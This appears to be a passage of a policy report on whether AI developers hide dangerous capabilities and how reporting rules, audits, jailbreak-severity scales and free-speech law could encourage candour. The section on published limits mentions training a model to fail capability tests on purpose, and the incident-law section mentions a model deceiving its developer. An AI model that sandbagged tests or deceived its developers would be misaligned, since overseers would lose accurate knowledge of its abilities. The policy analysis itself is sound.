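Visible safeguards can also cause confusion. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's post, an outside benchmarking company needed a day to find the cause. A classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, while the model weights had not changed.

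In September Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks done by typing commands. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber safeguards, which had interfered even though the tasks were unrelated to hacking. A developer that wanted to make its model look weaker could have published only the safeguarded score.

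### Why understating is costly

A developer that plays down its best model has a harder time attracting customers, researchers and investors. A false denial can also be illegal. In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur struck rich ore in Ontario. The following April it issued a press release that played down reports of a find, then announced a major discovery four days later. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that the release could violate securities law if it would mislead reasonable investors, who might sell their shares too cheaply.

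The same securities law applies to AI companies that sell shares, and it has become more relevant to xAI since its owner, SpaceX, went public on 12 June. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors could not use the law's main rule against misleading statements to sue over a pure omission. A company that falsely described its model as poor at hacking would therefore take a greater legal risk than one that published no hacking score.

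Competitors and independent benchmarking companies test new models, often within days of release. Their results make it hard for developers to understate general skills such as programming, which customers can also measure for themselves. Skills in hacking and biology are easier to understate, because outsiders usually get only the version with safeguards, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without safeguards.

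Employees know more than outsiders about what their companies' models can do. California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report such risks. Some employees are willing to criticize their employers in public. According to Jones, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In the remarks that Jones quotes, Coxon says the companies are racing toward superintelligence but does not accuse them of hiding test results.

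Government testing is probably the strongest check on what developers tell officials. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that, besides the three companies that agreed to Commerce Department tests in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their testing agreements from 2024. A developer that told officials its model was harmless would risk embarrassment if the tests showed otherwise. The tests do much less to stop a developer from saying little in public, because the government seldom publishes the results.

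Developers can even benefit from stressing danger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026), ABC News asked what the companies stood to gain and connected their warnings to an effort to shape how governments control AI. Since June, this incentive and the other pressures on the two companies that publish the most appear to have outweighed any fear of another Commerce letter.

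### No confirmed case

There is no confirmed public case of an AI developer hiding or playing down a dangerous capability because it feared export classification. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead announced greater cyber abilities in models they released after June.

The absence of known cases is stronger evidence that developers aren't hiding capabilities if such a case would probably have become public. Suppose someone in June saw a 30 percent chance that at least one leading developer would hide a capability for this reason. Hearing of no case by December should lower that estimate to about 8 percent if a case had an 80 percent chance of becoming public by then, but only to about 26 percent if it had a 20 percent chance.

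Some forms of understatement are easier to discover than others. A false claim about a widely used model would probably be discovered, because many competitors, officials and employees could contradict it. Deliberately weak testing would be harder to prove, since outsiders would have to get better results from the same model and then show that the developer had held back on purpose. A decision not to run a test could stay secret for years unless someone wrote down the reason. The lack of a confirmed case in six months is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have not lied about their best-known models, but it does little to show that no developer has avoided a test.

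## How can reporting rules avoid punishing candour?

A developer that finds and reports a dangerous ability gives officials a reason to restrict its model, which it could have avoided by never running the test. Reporting rules can make silence less attractive by protecting those who report, or by ensuring that officials learn the same facts anyway. Aviation regulators have about fifty years of experience with the first approach.

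### What pilots get for reporting

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the air traffic controller's clearance allowed them to fly. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but the warning never reached other airlines. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to a 1974 crash investigation that revealed how little safety information people in aviation shared.

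The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend pilots' licences, so it asked NASA to collect the reports, expecting people to be more open if they could stay anonymous. Under the procedure described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who has climbed above her assigned altitude by mistake sends NASA a form with her name on a separate strip. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes anything else in the report that could identify her. The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports and does not use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents.

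The pilot's immunity is limited. If the controller also noticed her mistake, the FAA can still investigate and find that she broke a rule. It will not fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent, she reported it within 10 days and the FAA had not found her in violation during the previous five years. This waiver does not cover a crime, an accident or a lapse that shows she is not competent to fly. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, without removing the names.

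NASA has received well over a million reports, and the FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached their confidentiality. This is good evidence that people trust the system, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because airlines and regulators made many other improvements over the same years.

AI developers differ from pilots in ways that weaken the comparison. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a few companies could have written a report about the most capable hacking model on the market. Pilots also usually report mistakes that are already over, while a developer may be reporting a danger in a product that millions of people are using. A waiver like the FAA's could spare a developer a fine, but it should not prevent the government from restricting a dangerous model, just as the FAA could still ground an aircraft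 with a cracked wing after waiving the pilot's punishment.

The FAA's policy for companies is a closer match. Under *AC 120-66C*, the agency forgoes enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. The Commerce Department could similarly promise not to impose a licence requirement over a jailbreak if the developer reports it within three days and fixes it within two weeks, unless attackers are already using it to cause serious harm. The promise would have helped Anthropic in June only if it had reported the bypass to officials before Amazon did, but it would have given Anthropic a reason to do so.

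The reports would have to go to someone other than BIS, the export-control office. CAISI has the expertise, but like BIS it is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer might reasonably expect anything it tells CAISI to reach the officials who can stop its sales. Congress could forbid CAISI from passing on the reports, or it could give the job to another department.

Aviation-style protection fits individual engineers better than it fits their employers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already protects some engineers by barring developers from punishing a covered employee for telling federal authorities or the state attorney general about a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on the investigation. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing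 or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who learned that managers had cancelled an awkward test might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

### Telling the government first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually give its maker time to fix it before they publish. In June 2024 a group of policy researchers proposed a similar procedure, coordinated disclosure, for dangerous abilities of AI models. Anyone who found such an ability would report it to a coordinator in the US government, who would alert the agencies able to prepare a defence. If an unreleased model were good at attacking the software in power stations, for example, the agencies could use the model to find and fix the flaws before its release.

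The same researchers warned that a vague definition of a reportable ability could produce both too many reports and too few. A company worried about liability for staying silent might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator. Another might report nothing because it could not tell whether the law's protections covered what it had found.

The US government has built part of this system, but its Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws, not the abilities of AI models. In June Anthropic promised to take part in the clearinghouse and to share the safeguards it builds after each significant jailbreak so officials can test them. But no federal law makes one office responsible for receiving reports about dangerous AI abilities or protects the companies that send them.

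Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026 before publishing them, which is the best evidence that developers will report first. The case also shows the main drawback of this approach, that outsiders may learn too little to judge the danger.

Officials may also have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it could want a flaw left unfixed. A deadline would limit this problem. Many security researchers publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, and a law could let developers announce that they had found a dangerous ability after the same period, unless officials persuaded an independent body to extend it. Developers could still withhold the instructions for using that ability.

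### Testing by outsiders

Outside testing makes silence less attractive even without immunity for those who report, because officials can then measure an ability themselves.

British testers have contributed the most to public reports so far. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that the UK AI Security Institute found, but none that CAISI found. The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan.

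Members of Congress worked on two proposals to strengthen CAISI in mid-2026. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the center's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million, and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private organizations to audit models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed overriding them, and in Transformer's view this had nearly ended the draft's chances in that Congress.

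More money would not be enough, because an honest developer gains nothing from a good test result if officials can ignore it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce cut it off, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Congress could require a written assessment from CAISI before Commerce restricts a model because of what it can do, with an exception for emergencies.

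Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require large developers to hire a private, independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes.

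The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not how dangerous its models are. The audit could still reveal that a company has skipped tests, which is otherwise very hard to detect. If a company's published safety framework promises a hacking test before every release and the company skips it, the auditor should notice. But the company writes the framework, so it could promise fewer tests. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and many AI safety researchers have never conducted a formal audit.

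### Published limits and a right of appeal

Commerce acted against Anthropic through a private letter, with no published standard and no procedure for an appeal. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. The unpublished White House framework has the same weakness. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

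Under a fairer procedure, officials would first publish a list of the abilities that concern them and the restriction that each level of ability can bring. Before acting, Commerce would show the developer its evidence and give it a few days to reply. Commerce would then give written reasons for its decision, and the developer could appeal to someone outside BIS. In an emergency, Commerce could act immediately, but its order would lapse after 14 days unless officials justified an extension. Under these rules, Anthropic would have learned on 12 June what the "national security threat" was, and the controls would have ended four days sooner unless officials had justified extending them.

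Parts of this procedure already exist, including the State Department's appeals and BIS's published limits for chips. But companies can design products to fall just below a published limit, as Nvidia did.

AI developers could do the same with a published limit on hacking ability. Officials could make this harder by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret, as examiners do for a driving theory test. They would also have to test the model without its safeguards, so that a developer could not pass just by making it refuse to answer. A developer could then get under the limit only by making the model less capable, which is what the limit is for, or by training it to fail the test on purpose, which testers cannot yet reliably detect.

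### A scale for jailbreaks

A published standard for jailbreaks would need some agreed way to measure how serious one is. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale with four criteria, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- *Breadth* is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
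- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could learn the technique.

An invented example shows how the scale might work. A researcher finds that a model will write an attack on one brand of office printer if she spreads the request over twenty carefully worded messages. The method works about once in thirty attempts, and she tells only the developer. A month later, someone posts a single prompt that works every time. The scores below, from 0 to 3, are also invented, because Anthropic did not publish a formula.

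| Criterion | Private finding | After the public post | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 | Weaker models can find the flaw but seldom write the attack |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | It works only for one brand of printer |
| Ease of weaponization | 0 | 3 | One prompt replaces twenty messages and many retries |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 | Anyone can copy the prompt |
| Total | 1 | 7 | |

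The total rises from 1 to 7 although the model is the same. Adding the scores can also mislead. A secret technique that made it possible to attack many kinds of power station, but took an expert a month to use, might score 3, 3, 0 and 0. Its total of 6 is lower than the printer prompt's, though it could do far more damage. Keeping the four scores in two pairs would be better, since capability gain and breadth measure how much an attacker gains, while the other two measure how soon an attack is likely. The printer prompt would then be a minor problem that needs a quick fix, and the power-station technique a serious one that leaves some time to act.

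If Commerce promised not to restrict a model over a jailbreak with low scores for capability gain and breadth, developers could report such findings with little risk. But a developer should not do the scoring alone. Anthropic has an interest in such a scale because, by its own account, Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain. The scale also rates only jailbreaks already found, while officials in June were worried about the ones that might follow.

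### A public summary and a confidential annex

Developers could also publish a summary and give the details only to officials. State laws in California, New York and Illinois already divide information in roughly this way, as does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. New York's law is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

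| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025 |
| Training operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | Usually more than 10²⁵ |
| Public report on a new model | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
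| Confidential report | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full report on each model |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office |

In all three states, only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish risk assessments or send confidential ones. Every developer of a covered model has to report incidents, and must do so within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

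California and New York define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Illinois uses much the same definition. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable hurt nobody and would not have counted. A developer that discovered an alarming ability in an unreleased model would not have to file an incident report either, though the ability might appear in its next confidential summary. The EU code is broader in some respects. It gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured. A jailbreak that undermined the company's safety case could also require an updated report to the AI Office.

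Many leading models may fall outside the state laws, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's usual threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the state's definition.

California and New York let a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Neither state lists fear of an export licence requirement as a reason to redact. A developer could still describe an alarming hacking result as a matter of national security, and a reader of the redacted document could not tell whether security or fear of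 a licence requirement was the stronger motive. An outside auditor who read both versions could at least check whether the public summary was fair.

None of the three state laws appears to stop a company's own report from being used against it. California exempts incident reports and confidential summaries from public records requests, but it lets officials send incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. New York officials may pass on both incident reports and confidential summaries, and they must consider sending both to the attorney general, who can sue the company. A report filed in New York could therefore reach BIS, which could use it as grounds for a letter. California and New York do excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but this does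 not help a company whose report is accurate and alarming.

The fines for not reporting are small compared with what a developer could lose if a report led the government to order its model offline. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's original figures were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, half of it from its best model, would lose about $12 million if the government made that model unavailable for 18 days. If the developer expected an accurate report to bring such an order, even a guaranteed $1 million fine for silence would not make reporting worthwhile.

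Limiting how officials may use the annex would encourage candour more than a higher fine would. The law could let officials act against a danger described in the annex but forbid them to fine the developer for disclosing it. It could also forbid them to pass the disclosure to BIS before the developer has had a chance to fix the problem. Officials could still use evidence they obtained elsewhere, as the FAA can.

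### Dangerous findings and careless companies

Critics of openness can point out that some findings are dangerous even in summary. If a developer announces that its model has found a new way to make a virus more contagious, other people learn that such a way exists and that a model of that strength can find it, and they may succeed sooner because they know the search is worthwhile. Some physicists faced this problem in 1940 and withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of nuclear secrecy according to which German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it.

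A confidential annex answers most of this objection. The developer can give officials the details and tell the public only that it found a serious biological risk and what it has done about it. In rare cases even that statement may reveal too much, and a delay is then reasonable. The graphite case also involved one laboratory measurement that an enemy could not easily check. Many dangerous AI abilities will appear in several companies' models within months, so secrecy gains less time, and defenders need the warning.

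A careless company could exploit immunity by releasing a model after little testing, waiting for users to discover problems, and then reporting them in time to avoid punishment. The aviation system deals with this by excluding deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and people with a recent violation. Those exclusions would stop the worst abuses by AI developers, but spending little on testing is neither an accident nor clearly a violation. Immunity should therefore require the developer to have run the tests it promised in its own framework. People harmed by a model should also keep their right to sue, because the government's promise of immunity to a company should not leave victims to bear the loss.

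### Free speech and licences to publish

The First Amendment limits the US government's control over what developers publish. The limits differ for test reports, model weights and access to a hosted model.

A test report is ordinary human speech about a matter of public concern. If the government simply forbade a company to publish one, a court would treat the order as a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify such an order. That standard would be difficult to meet for the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies and the government both said there was no immediate threat. This may be one reason officials relied on consultation.

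Courts are more tolerant of licensing systems, in which officials review something before its release under fixed rules. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that such a system needs if it covers protected speech:

- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The controls on Anthropic would do badly on this test because Lutnick's letters set out no standard for approval. A licensing system with published limits, deadlines and appeals would do much better, so these changes would make the system easier to defend in court as well as making developers less afraid to report.

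Lawyers disagree about whether AI models are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly give instructions to a machine, whereas programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. An essay in Lawfare instead describes language models as models of "pure speech" and argues that restrictions on them should have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

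A model's answers may have a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than its weights. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) bases the case for protecting them on Americans' right to receive information from any source and developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which data to train on. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot may express an opinion that nobody at the company holds, which makes it hard to see that opinion as a message from one person to another. The essay accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

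The argument about weights is more persuasive, because nobody reads model weights to learn what their author thinks. But the Supreme Court has not decided the question, and the Bernstein ruling on encryption code is not binding. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, the government could win a narrow case. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. By the same reasoning, a court might uphold a rule against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, though it would be less likely to uphold a rule that stopped a foreign customer from asking a model to summarise a contract.

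*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for courts to settle the question. The government would lose some speed and secrecy, but a judge would be less likely to strike down the whole system during an emergency.

Free speech law also limits rules that force companies to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report a model's score on a hacking test should be easier to defend, because the score is a fact about a product, not an opinion on a political controversy. Requiring a company to declare its model "dangerous" would be more vulnerable to challenge. Legislators who want candid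 reports therefore have a constitutional as well as a practical reason to ask companies for test results and let someone else judge the danger.
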